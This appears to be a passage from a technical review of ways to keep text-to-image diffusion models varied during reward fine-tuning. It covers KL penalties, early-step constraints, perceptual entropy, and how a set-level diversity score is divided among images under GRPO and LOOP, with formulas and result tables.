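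A fixed floor of 0.85 admits the side view at 0.9 and excludes the smear at 0.5. But one floor is unlikely to suit every prompt, because ordinary images of a difficult prompt score lower. When Khanuja and colleagues trained their prompt-writing model, a single fidelity floor would have penalised many prompts before training had changed anything, so they set each prompt's floor at the average score of its ordinary samples. Only images below the floor lose reward, in proportion to their shortfall.

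No choice of threshold helps if the scorer gives unusual images low scores. The problem is smaller in robotics, where *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) gives a diversity bonus only to attempts that complete the task. A robot that picks up a cup in an odd way has still completed the task. PickScore and ImageReward, however, measure taste, which can favour what is common. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that two preference scorers pushed images towards White people. If such a scorer were used to apply the threshold, images of Black people would tend to fall below it more often, and those that did would get no diversity bonus even if they were rare in the group.

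A score that only checks whether the image matches the prompt is less vulnerable, since an elephant seen from behind still matches a prompt for an elephant. But ugly images can match the prompt too, so Khanuja and colleagues, who already penalised low fidelity and long prompts, added a second threshold for each prompt, based on a human-preference score.

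## The case for restraining the model instead of paying for variety

A threshold adds another setting to a diversity bonus, alongside the encoder, the distance and the weight, and a poor choice of any of them can distort what a model learns. A pretrained generator already produces some side views of elephants, and reward fine-tuning removes them. Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model may be enough to keep that variety without a bonus or any of its settings.

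A KL penalty helps preserve variety without measuring it, so nobody has to decide whether a new pose counts for more than a new background. It is also harder to exploit. A diversity bonus can reward smears and slight changes of shade because they raise a diversity score. A KL penalty rewards neither, and smears increase the penalty because the pretrained model seldom produces them. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) gives naturalness and diversity as its reasons for staying close to the pretrained model.

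*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty clearly preserved diversity. When He and colleagues trained a model to render text, a human-preference score that wasn't part of the reward fell from 9.70 to 8.32 without a KL penalty and rose to 9.89 with one.

### What the KL penalty charges at each step

In practice, training adds up the divergence between the two models at each denoising step. The total is an upper bound on the divergence between their distributions of finished images. Passaro and colleagues object that such a penalty constrains the path from noise to image rather than the finished images. The penalty can increase when the path changes, even if the distribution of finished images stays the same.

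The cost of one step is the squared distance between the two models' predicted means, divided by twice the variance of the noise. For a flow model, it can be written in terms of $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$, the velocities that the tuned and reference models predict. Let $t$ run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the image). With the noise level that Liu and colleagues use in *Flow-GRPO*, $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ for a constant $a$, the cost is

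$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{a}\right)^2 \frac{1-t}{t}\, \lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

With steps of equal length, only the factor $(1-t)/t$ changes from step to step. It is 1/9 at $t = 0.9$, near the start, and 9 at $t = 0.1$, near the end, so the same difference in velocity adds 81 times as much to the divergence near the end. The divergence measures how easily an observer could tell the two models apart from their samples, and early steps add so much noise that a shift in the predicted mean is hard to detect.

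### Why the early steps matter most

The early denoising steps settle an image's layout. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues branched several images from the same noisy array at different points in the chain and compared the finished images with DreamSim. The later the branching point, the more alike the images were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity.

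Earlier work supports this. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) started images with a tuned model, finished them with the pretrained model, and found that the tuned model's changes in the noisiest steps affected the results most. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) likewise found that early steps select a mode and later ones add fine detail.

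*DiverseGRPO* therefore replaces the KL penalty with a squared distance between the two models' predicted means, and applies it only to the first four steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \bar x_\theta - \bar x_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 & \text{in steps 1 to 4} \\ 0 & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

The formula for those four steps is the same except that it no longer divides by the variance of the noise. With the noise schedule above, the gap between the means is $\Delta t\,(1 + a^2/2)$ times the gap between the velocities, so a given velocity gap gets the same penalty in each of the four steps. The table uses ten equal steps and sets both the KL penalty at $t = 0.5$ and the new constraint's penalty in its active steps to 1.

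| Time $t$ | Cost under the KL penalty | Cost under the early-step constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0 |

If the velocity gap were the same at every step, the first four steps would contribute only about 4% of the total KL penalty. The new constraint applies the whole penalty to those four steps, leaving the model free to refine details in later ones.

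Four steps make up 40% of the ten-step training chain for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but two thirds of the six-step chain for FLUX.1-dev. Constraining more steps improved diversity further, but the gains were limited. Liu and colleagues left the ordinary KL penalty out of their baseline because it slowed the rise in quality so much that they considered a direct comparison infeasible. Their experiments therefore don't show that the early-step constraint works better than that penalty.

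The same idea works without a penalty. Barceló and colleagues train only the later generation steps. They add noise to an image until it is partly destroyed, generate several new endings from that point, and train only on those endings. Jena and colleagues train the model without restraint but blend its predictions with the pretrained model's during generation. The blend starts with only the pretrained model's predictions and shifts to the tuned model's by the end. Users can adjust this shift without retraining. In a study with 36 participants, this method beat the unrestrained model on both diversity and quality.

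### Why an entropy constraint fails

Developers of language models often fight collapse by rewarding entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The obvious equivalent for images is to reward the entropy of each denoising step. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, show why this doesn't work. A step is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_t^2 \Delta t$ in each of $d$ dimensions, so its entropy is

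$$\mathcal{H}_t = \frac{d}{2}\Big[1 + \log\big(2\pi\sigma_t^2\Delta t\big)\Big]$$

The noise schedule fixes the variance of the Gaussian, and training changes only the mean, which doesn't appear in this formula. A generator that turns every seed into the same front view of an elephant still adds as much noise at each step as it did before training. Tan and colleagues confirmed that the entropy stayed nearly constant while the variety of the images fell. The KL penalty doesn't have this problem, because it compares the means.

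Their replacement, perceptual entropy, measures how much the noise changes what an image looks like. At each step, the program decodes two arrays into images: the predicted mean $m$, and the array $x_{t-1}$ that the sampler drew around it. An encoder $\phi$ converts both images into embeddings, and

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \phi(x_{t-1}) - \phi(m) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\right] + \text{constant}$$

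The value is high if the noise still changes what the encoder detects. Tan and colleagues' Perc-EC adds this value to the reward with a weight $\lambda$. Their Perc-VC first subtracts the same quantity computed on the raw arrays, so it rewards only visual change beyond what the amount of noise would explain. They put both in the reward because a separate loss term made training unstable.

The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev tuned on PickScore. The perceptual methods used PickScore's own encoder. The Vendi scores were calculated on sets of 100 images per prompt with a different encoder, DINO, a forerunner of DINOv3.

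| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 1.089 | 5.14 |
| Reward only | 0.243 | 1.375 | 2.82 |
| With KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 3.64 |
| With ordinary entropy | 0.240 | 1.362 | 2.74 |
| With Perc-VC, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 0.246 | 1.489 | 3.61 |
| With Perc-EC, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.240 | 1.446 | 4.10 |
| With Perc-EC, $\lambda = 0.10$ | 0.235 | 1.340 | 6.41 |

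Ordinary entropy preserved no variety, as the formula predicts. Perc-VC preserved as much variety as the KL penalty and scored higher on quality, but Tan and colleagues tried only one KL weight, 0.001, and another might have done better. At its larger weight, Perc-EC made the model more varied than it was before tuning.

That last result shows how close the method is to a bonus, since a penalty for leaving the pretrained model would not normally make the model more varied than it was at the start. Perceptual entropy also requires an encoder, so it loses the main advantage of restraint, which is not needing one. It never compares an image with the others in its set. Its link to variety relies on an approximation about single steps, so the evidence that it prevents collapse comes from experiments like this one.

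### Penalising only suspicious images

*GARDO* applies its KL penalty to about a tenth of the images. The paper argues that a high score does harm only if it is wrong, so images with trustworthy scores don't need the penalty.

To find the untrustworthy scores, they rank the images in each batch with the training reward and with two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. If $w$ is the share of the batch that an image beats on a given score, its uncertainty is

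$$\mathcal{U}(x) = w_{\text{training reward}}(x) - \text{mean}\big(w_{\text{other scorers}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose a picture shows a shop sign with perfectly legible text, but the street around it is blurred and noisy. The picture beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores, so its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. A picture that beats 60% of the batch on every score has an uncertainty of 0. The penalty applies only to the most uncertain images.

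GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one when the divergence passes a limit, or after a set number of updates if it doesn't. He et al. found that a fixed reference increasingly holds training back because the penalty keeps growing as the model improves.

The table shows results for GARDO without its diversity term, so they show the effect of the selective penalty and the resets. Diversity is the mean cosine distance between images generated from the same prompt, multiplied by 100. The two comparison runs omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

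| Training | Text accuracy, 600 steps | Diversity | Object score, 2,000 steps | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 21.73 |
| Selective penalty with resets | 0.91 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 19.98 |

With the selective penalty, the model learned about as fast as with no penalty. It kept much of its variety on the object task, but on the text task it kept little more than the unpenalised run. Part of the speed may come from the penalty being weaker overall. Its weight was 0.04 on a tenth of the images, an average of 0.004, compared with 0.01 on every image in the ordinary version. A run with a weight of 0.004 on every image would show how much the selection contributes.

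Resets also undermine restraint as a way to preserve variety, because each one makes the current model, with whatever variety it has left, the new standard. If the penalty applied to every image and each period between resets lasted long enough to reach its optimum, $N$ periods with weight $\beta$ would end with the same model as one period with weight $\beta/N$. In the two-view elephant example, with a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, front views would outnumber side views by 2.7 to 1 after one period and by 148 to 1 after five. He and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their method doesn't explicitly promote diversity, so they added a separate term for it.

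### Stopping early

Early stopping is the simplest restraint. A developer saves copies of the model during training and keeps one from before the images become too alike. Someone still has to judge variety to pick the copy, but this judgment isn't used in training, so the model cannot learn to exploit it. In the two-view example, stopping at time 10 leaves 27% side views and achieves 46% of the possible gain in reward, while stopping at time 20 leaves 12% and achieves 76%.

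In theory, early stopping and a KL penalty can give the same result. Under the replicator equation, stopping at time $t$ leaves each view with its original share multiplied by $e^{\bar r_k t}$ and rescaled. If all images of a view score the same, a fully trained model with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 1/t$ has exactly these shares. Early stopping would then reach them with less training.

In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty was not equivalent to stopping training early. With a suitable KL weight, their model matched the high reward of an unpenalised model while preserving image quality, although training took longer. One possible reason is that many different images can earn full reward for, say, showing the right number of objects. A long run with a penalty can find the ones that the pretrained model would also have been likely to produce, while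 a model stopped early may not yet produce the right number reliably.

Jena and colleagues analyse a related method applied after training. Many developers store the results of fine-tuning as a small set of changes to the pretrained weights, called a LoRA adapter. Multiplying these changes by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model part way back to its pretrained state, and users can choose the number without retraining. However, like the ordinary KL penalty, scaling the adapter restrains the late steps as well as the early ones.

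### Slow learning and inherited biases

A penalty strong enough to preserve variety can also prevent useful learning. He et al. trained models to draw between one and nine objects, then tested them on ten as well. Before training, the model drew the correct number 28% of the time for one to nine objects and 1% of the time for ten. The table shows accuracy after 2,000 steps.

| KL weight | One to nine objects | Ten objects |
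|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| None | 77% | 28% |

The right weight is also hard to predict. Jena and colleagues got good images from Stable Diffusion XL with a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. Each weight they tried took 32 GPU-hours of training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) finds that a strong penalty slows learning, and its method adapts the penalty's strength to each image's reward.

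Even with a well-chosen weight, a KL penalty preserves the reference model's faults along with its variety. When Onoda and colleagues gave FLUX.1-dev neutral prompts about a person, it drew women 91% of the time, and a KL penalty would work against any attempt to change that. Jena and colleagues use the term "reference mismatch" for the general problem that the images people prefer may have features the reference model lacks.

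The case for restraint depends on the reference model already having variety to preserve, and some reference models have little. Tan and colleagues measured a Vendi score of 2.77 for Qwen-Image, which its developers had already tuned on preferences and rewards. That is slightly below the score of FLUX.1-dev after unrestrained tuning.

How a developer samples from the reference model also matters. *Centered Reward Distillation* uses the pretrained model with guidance as its reference, because the images can be much worse without guidance. But guidance also makes the reference's images less varied.

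### Views that the model no longer produces

The KL penalty is better at preventing strange images than at preserving rare ones. It averages over the tuned model's own images, so it is small when a view disappears. If 10% of the pretrained model's elephants are side views and the tuned model makes none, while the other views keep their relative proportions, the divergence is $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$. Raising some other view from 0.1% of the images to 10% would give a divergence of 0.37, more than three times as much.

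Restraining the early denoising steps helps because the views the model still produces and those it has stopped producing start from the same kind of noise. A constraint on these steps can act where the views separate, even if the model has not produced a side view for some time. In later steps, the penalty applies only to arrays that are already turning into front views.

Developers can also mix in the pretraining loss. Alongside the reward, the model keeps practising its original task on captioned images:

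$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2$$

The weight $\eta$ sets how much this loss counts. The loss is averaged over real images, so the model keeps learning from a side-view photograph of an elephant even after it has stopped generating side views. The method requires a suitable collection of captioned images, and it reinforces any imbalance in that collection. Zhang and colleagues used this loss at Pinterest, but quality scores still fell when skin tone was the only reward.

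*RefMix* restores lost views without a penalty or diversity score by having the pretrained model start most of the training images. A model that relied on chance to find a lost view would have to generate about 3,000 images for a 95% probability of finding one that makes up 0.1% of its output, according to the formula that Kim and colleagues derive.

They also tested a simpler version that draws on a stored bank of 48 images per prompt, made by the pretrained model. This resembles mixing in pretraining data, except that the stored images' rewards are compared with those of new images, so training pushes the model away from stored images that score badly. In the table, the current model alone generates every test image, and diversity is the mean DINOv3 distance between images generated from the same prompt.

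| Source of extra training images | Object score | Diversity | Text accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.718 | 0.100 | 0.933 | 0.102 |
| Stored images | 0.334 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Best half of stored images | 0.583 | 0.181 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| *RefMix* | 0.769 | 0.076 | 0.942 | 0.069 |

The stored images ruined text rendering, partly because they became harder to fit as the model changed. Replacing them every five updates with images from the current model removed that mismatch but didn't restore the object score.

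The last row shows that *RefMix* makes the tuned model itself less varied than ordinary training does. Diversity increases when the pretrained model also runs the first tenth of the steps in generating each new image. At the same reward as the ordinary tuned model, *RefMix* then produced 44% more diversity on the object task, 40% more on the text task and 12% more with PickScore as the reward. Giving an ordinary tuned model the same start also increased its diversity, but generally lowered the reward more. *RefMix* apparently trains the tuned model to finish layouts that the pretrained model has begun, so running the tuned model alone loses the variety.

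## How a score for a whole set is divided among its images

A diversity score applies to a whole set of images, unlike a KL penalty, which applies to each image separately. Policy gradient training raises or lowers the probability of individual images, so a developer has to decide how much of the set's score each image receives. Some ways of dividing the score make training noisy, and one obvious way cancels the bonus completely under GRPO.

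### Giving every image the whole score

Let $F$ be the score of $M$ images that the model generates independently for one prompt, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of image $i$'s log-probability, added up over its denoising steps. The log-probability of the set is the sum of the images' log-probabilities, so the formula for a single image carries over:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[F] = \mathbb{E}\Big[F(x_1, \dots, x_M) \sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i\Big]$$

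One rule multiplies each image's gradient by the full score for the set. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, even if the score has no derivative. *CASI* (2026) uses the same rule for sets of search queries and notes that a single score for the set doesn't show which members helped.

Suppose a set contains three identical front views of an elephant and one side view, with a distance of 1 between the two views. The mean pairwise distance is 0.5, and all of it depends on the side view, but each front view also gets 0.5. Training can still make side views more common, because they occur more often in high-scoring sets, but this takes many sets. If a model draws 80% front views in groups of 16, changing one image from front to side raises the expected score by only 0.075, while the score varies by chance between groups with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

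GRPO removes even this weak signal. If all images in a group receive $F$, the group mean is also $F$, and every advantage is zero. Adding a quality score $q_i$ for each image doesn't help, because in the reward $q_i + \lambda F$ the shared term cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and it doesn't affect the standard deviation. The model trains exactly as it would without the bonus, however large $\lambda$ is.

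Pinterest's skin-tone reward gave every image in a set the same score. This worked because Zhang and colleagues normalised rewards over the whole training batch. With 128 prompts in a batch, a set's own score made up only 1/128 of the mean, so subtracting the mean left 127/128 of the signal.

Sharing one score across the set still gives individual images a noisy signal. Suppose 13 of 16 dentists fall in the lightest skin-tone class and one falls in each of the other three. The parity distance is 0.65, worse than the untuned model's average of 0.556 on occupations. If the batch average is near 0.556, all 16 images get a negative advantage, including the three dentists with darker skin. This may be one reason skin-tone balance improved only modestly.

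### Crediting each image with what it adds

A less noisy method gives each image its marginal contribution, the set's score minus the score of the set without that image. Writing $X$ for the set and $X_{-i}$ for the set without image $i$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[F] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(F(X) - F(X_{-i})\big)\, g_i\Big]$$

Subtracting $F(X_{-i})$ doesn't change the average. Probabilities add up to one, so $g_i$ averages to zero over the images the model could have drawn. $F(X_{-i})$ doesn't depend on image $i$, so its product with $g_i$ also averages to zero.

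For the three front views and one side view, the contributions are as follows:

| Set score | Score of the set | Contribution of each front view | Contribution of the side view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.50 | −0.17 | +0.50 |
| $\log\det(K+I)$ | 2.08 | +0.29 | +0.69 |
| Vendi score | 1.75 | −0.14 | +0.75 |

All three scores now favour the side view in a single group. Chen and colleagues adopted this form for the log-determinant because giving every response the full score made the gradient too noisy, especially in large groups. They prove that each contribution lies between 0 and $\log(1+M)$. For embeddings of length 1, the range is narrower, from $\log(1 + 1/M)$ for an image in a set of identical images to $\log 2$ for an image unlike all the others. *SetPO* (2026), which presents a method for language models, proves that an item's contribution under that method's diversity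 score falls whenever the item becomes more similar to any other in its set.

Removing an image from a score based on a similarity matrix takes little extra computation. It only means deleting one row and one column, so no image has to pass through the vision network again.

The proof requires the siblings to be independent of image $i$. If all images in a group start from the same noise, as they do in *GARDO*, they are independent only given that noise. The formula then increases the variety among images from one starting point, whereas users normally get variety by changing the seed.

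Miao and colleagues gave a different justification in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*. They were concerned that one reward for a whole set is too sparse for stable training, and borrowed marginal contributions from the theory of submodular functions, which describe diminishing returns. They state that the score must be monotone, meaning that adding an image never lowers it, and that both of their rewards meet this condition.

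The condition holds for mutual information, since an extra image cannot reduce what a set reveals about the reference images. It fails for MMD. Let the reference set contain one front view and one side view, with similarity 1 between images of the same view and 0 otherwise. In the table, the reward is the first similarity minus the other two:

| Generated images | Twice the similarity to references | Similarity within generated set | Similarity within references | Reward |
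|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front, side | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Front, side, front | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The second front view lowers the reward by 1/3. The same happens with any kernel that treats the two views alike and rates copies as more similar than different views.

The negative contribution doesn't undermine the method, because the proof of unbiasedness doesn't assume monotonicity. It is useful here because it leads training to make redundant front views less likely.

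Onoda and colleagues apply marginal contributions to their coverage reward, which adds up the best score in each target category. An image's contribution in a category is its lead over the runner-up, or zero if it isn't the best. If four images score 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 as side views, the top one gets 0.3 and the others get nothing, even though the second is a fair side view. In their main experiments, they therefore average an image's improvement over many smaller subsets of the group, so a runner-up gets credit in the subsets that leave out the winner. They also subtract from image $i$'s credit the average credit of the other images, recomputed without image $i$ so that this baseline doesn't depend on it.

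*SPIRAL* (2026), a method for language models, instead rules out leave-one-out estimators, arguing that all members of a set must share one reward. It credits each response with the average score of the sets it belongs to. The derivation above doesn't support ruling out leave-one-out estimators, because subtracting $F(X_{-i})$ leaves the expected update unchanged.

In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a language model that had to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions. With four samples per question, the squared error was 0.078 for averaging over sets and 0.074 for marginal contributions. With eight samples, the errors were 0.074 and 0.077, respectively. The two approaches seem to work about equally well, but averaging over sets requires more samples than one set contains.

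### Rewarding each image's distance from its siblings

Many bonuses, including DRIFT's, skip the set score and reward an image for its own average distance from its siblings:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Such a bonus follows the gradient of the mean pairwise distance $D$ exactly, up to a constant factor. Each pair's distance counts once in $D$ but contributes to the rewards of both images. Averaging over all groups gives

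$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i c_i\, g_i\Big] = \frac{M}{2}\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[D]$$

The factor $M/2$ changes only the size of the update. In the earlier example with 80% front views and groups of 16, a side view's own average distance is 0.6 higher than a front view's on average. With the shared score, the difference is 0.075 and the random variation is slightly larger.

Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, weakens the bonus. The mean of the $c_i$ is $D$, and image $i$ belongs to a fraction $2/M$ of the pairs in $D$. The subtraction therefore removes that fraction of the signal:

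$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i (c_i - D)\, g_i\Big] = \Big(1 - \frac{2}{M}\Big) \frac{M}{2}\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[D]$$

In a set of two, each image is the same distance from the other, so both rewards equal the mean. Subtracting the mean therefore leaves zero for both, whether the images are copies or completely different.

This happens because an unusual image also raises the rewards of the other images in its group. In the group of four, the side view increases each front view's average distance to the other images from 0 to 1/3. This raises the group mean, which GRPO subtracts from the side view's own reward. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament in which each sample gains by beating the others, so raising their rewards counts against it.

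The next question is how much this matters beside a quality score. If the aim is to maximise average quality plus $\lambda D$, the marginal contribution of image $i$ is

$$\frac{q_i - \bar q}{M-1} + \frac{2\lambda\,(c_i - D)}{M-2}$$

where $\bar q$ is the group's average quality. GRPO without division by the standard deviation uses $(q_i - \bar q) + \lambda(c_i - D)$. The two agree in direction if the developer multiplies $\lambda$ by $2(M-1)/(M-2)$, a correction that Gao and colleagues derive in a more general form:

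| Images in the group | Bonus signal left after subtracting the mean | Weight needed to match the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | No weight works |
| 4 | 50% | $3\lambda$ |
| 8 | 75% | $2.33\lambda$ |
| 16 | 88% | $2.14\lambda$ |
| 24 | 92% | $2.09\lambda$ |

For groups of 8 to 24 images, which are common for image generators, the distortion has the same effect as setting the weight to a little less than half its intended value. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ by experiment will correct for this without noticing.

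DRIFT doesn't need this correction because it normalises its bonus separately. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the marginal contribution to $D$ within a group is $\frac{2}{M-2}(c_i - D)$. Normalisation removes the constant and the positive factor, so DRIFT's average distances $c_i$ produce the same advantages as exact marginal contributions, except when its cap on large distances takes effect.

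Multiplying quality by diversity causes a problem that retuning cannot fix. With a reward of $q_i(1 + \lambda c_i)$ and two images, the first image's advantage is

$$A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d_{12})$$

Two equally good images get zero advantage whether or not they differ. If one is slightly better, a larger distance between them strengthens the push towards the better one, so the bonus speeds up collapse. The density scaling of Shekhawat and colleagues has a similar flaw in groups of two, because both images have the same crowding measure and only their quality determines which one training favours.

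Gao and colleagues tested this kind of reward on a language model with 9 billion parameters. They trained it on open-ended requests and counted the distinct answers among ten samples. Their own method, Team-GRPO, uses marginal contributions.

| Training | Distinct answers, groups of 2 | Distinct answers, groups of 8 | Quality of one answer, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
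| GRPO | 2.65 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 4.56 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

With GRPO, the model lost variety despite the bonus, even in groups of eight. In groups of two, raising the bonus weight made its training samples more alike, as the formula predicts. The algebra doesn't depend on the medium, so the same should happen with images, although the size of the effect may differ. Exact credit slightly lowers single-answer quality. Gao and colleagues calculate that in groups of four or more, its gradient is 1.1 to 2.1 times as noisy at matched scale.

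### When an image changes its siblings' rewards

When each image's reward is its average distance from the others in its set, changing one image changes the others' total reward by exactly as much as its own. Rewarding each image for its own score therefore follows the gradient of the set's average score. This doesn't hold for other rewards, because they lack that symmetry.

Consider the cluster-size bonus from *DiverseGRPO*, $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, in a group of 16. Fifteen images are fixed, and the last is either a front view or a side view:

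| The other 15 images | Gain in the image's own bonus from being a side view | Gain in the group's total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 9 front, 5 three-quarter, 1 side | 1.56 | 1.01 |
| 10 front, 5 three-quarter | 2.79 | 3.38 |

In the first group, the new side view lowers the existing one's bonus from 4.00 to 2.83, so the group gains less than the image does. The second group has no other side view whose bonus could fall. The ratio of the group's gain to the image's gain varies between groups, so no single weight can correct the mismatch. The mismatch is less serious in large groups, where the total always changes by about half as much as the image's own bonus.

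The log-ratio reward in *HoloFair* is close to exact in large groups. In such a group, each image lowers the other images' rewards by a total of about 1, whichever category it joins. Because this total is nearly constant, it has almost no effect on the gradient.

Nearest-sibling distance behaves worse. If a copy of the side view replaces one front view in the earlier group of 23 identical front views and one side view, the group's total falls from 1 to 0. The front view and its replacement both score 0, so the new image's own score doesn't reflect the drop it caused.

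Marginal contributions would make this worse, because the second side view would get negative credit for lowering the first one's score. Dividing a set score exactly doesn't correct flaws in the score itself. The method of He and colleagues uses this distance only to scale positive advantages, so it doesn't follow the gradient of any nearest-sibling score.

### Two meanings of "leave one out"

The phrase "leave-one-out" also describes a common baseline that has nothing to do with marginal contributions. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, propose LOOP, short for leave-one-out PPO. It subtracts the average reward of the other images:

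$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Image $i$'s marginal contribution is the set's score minus the score recalculated without that image. LOOP, by contrast, leaves only the image's reward out of an average.

For per-image rewards, the LOOP baseline doesn't depend on image $i$, so the estimate is unbiased. Gupta and colleagues prefer it to the plain group mean, which they call biased, but for these rewards the two baselines give estimates that differ only by a factor of $M/(M-1)$.

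With a set-level reward, the siblings' rewards depend on image $i$, and LOOP has the same problem as GRPO. A shared score cancels, because $F$ minus the average of the siblings' $F$ is zero. A distance bonus disappears in groups of two. In larger groups, LOOP's advantages equal GRPO's advantages before division by the standard deviation, multiplied by $M/(M-1)$, so the balance between quality and diversity stays the same.

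LOOP improves training on per-image rewards. On a test of whether Stable Diffusion 2 gives objects the right colours, LOOP scored 0.786 with four images per prompt, compared with 0.682 for the method of Black and colleagues. With two images per prompt it scored 0.679, no better than the older method. The comparison holds the number of prompts fixed but not the amount of computation, because the four-image version generates more images for each prompt.

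### Dividing by the standard deviation

Unlike LOOP, standard GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. *Expand and Prune* (2025) reports that most rewards cluster near the mean, so the standard deviation is often small, and dividing by it magnifies small distances as well as small differences in quality.

Suppose three images are identical and the fourth is at distance $\delta$ from each of them. The fourth image's average distance to the others is $\delta$, and each of the other three has an average of $\delta/3$. Subtracting the group mean gives the fourth image an advantage of $\delta/2$, which is 0.3 for a new pose at distance 0.6 and 0.003 for a slight change of shade at distance 0.006. If the advantages are then divided by the group's standard deviation, they become +1.73 for the fourth image and −0.58 for each of the others, for any $\delta > 0$.

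Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This constant also limits the magnification, but only once the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the division, using no KL penalty and no diversity bonus. The preference score is HPSv3, which wasn't part of the reward.

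| Training | Task score | Preference score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, text task | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| With division, text task | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Without division, text task | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Untuned, object task | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| With division, object task | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Without division, object task | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |

Removing the division barely lowered the task score. It prevented about a third of the loss of diversity on the text task but only 5% on the object task. He and colleagues conclude that the change is useful but not sufficient. This agrees with the replicator equation, in which the lower-scoring view still disappears without normalisation, but more slowly.

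The division also changes the effect of a diversity bonus, by an amount that varies irregularly with group size. Gao and colleagues calculated how often a model with four possible answers would give the best one after training with a bonus for answers that differ from others in the same group. The division lowered this share from 87.5% to 68.6% in groups of four and from 79.2% to 71.3% in groups of eight, but made almost no difference in groups of six (81.3% and 81.4%). A bonus weight that works for one group size may therefore fail for another.

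Onoda and colleagues divide the credits for each target category by that category's standard deviation before adding them together. This stops a category with widely spread scores from dominating the others. But if no image in the group belongs to a category, that category's scores may differ only because of classifier noise, and the division gives this noise the same weight as a real difference in another category.

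### Credit across the denoising steps

After an image receives its share of the set's score, training must distribute that share over the steps that produced the image. GRPO gives every step the same advantage, which is unbiased but noisy, as is giving every image the same set score. In a picture of an elephant, an early step that fixed the viewpoint gets the same credit as a late step that sharpened the skin, although the early steps account for most of the variety among images.

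Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that repeating the final reward at every step also encourages reward hacking, because the model can find shortcuts that raise the score without improving the picture. Their method, SGPO, divides generation into three stages and uses a different reward in each:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \lambda_t \lVert x_t - x_T \rVert^2 & \text{early} \\ r(x_0, c) + \Delta_t \lVert \hat x_t - \hat x_{t-1} \rVert^2 & \text{middle} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \hat x_t - x^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2 & \text{late} \end{cases}$$

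The early reward encourages the model to move away from the initial noise $x_T$, with a weight $\lambda_t$ that increases with the signal-to-noise ratio. Yan and colleagues leave the preference score out of this reward because they consider it too weakly related to such noisy arrays.

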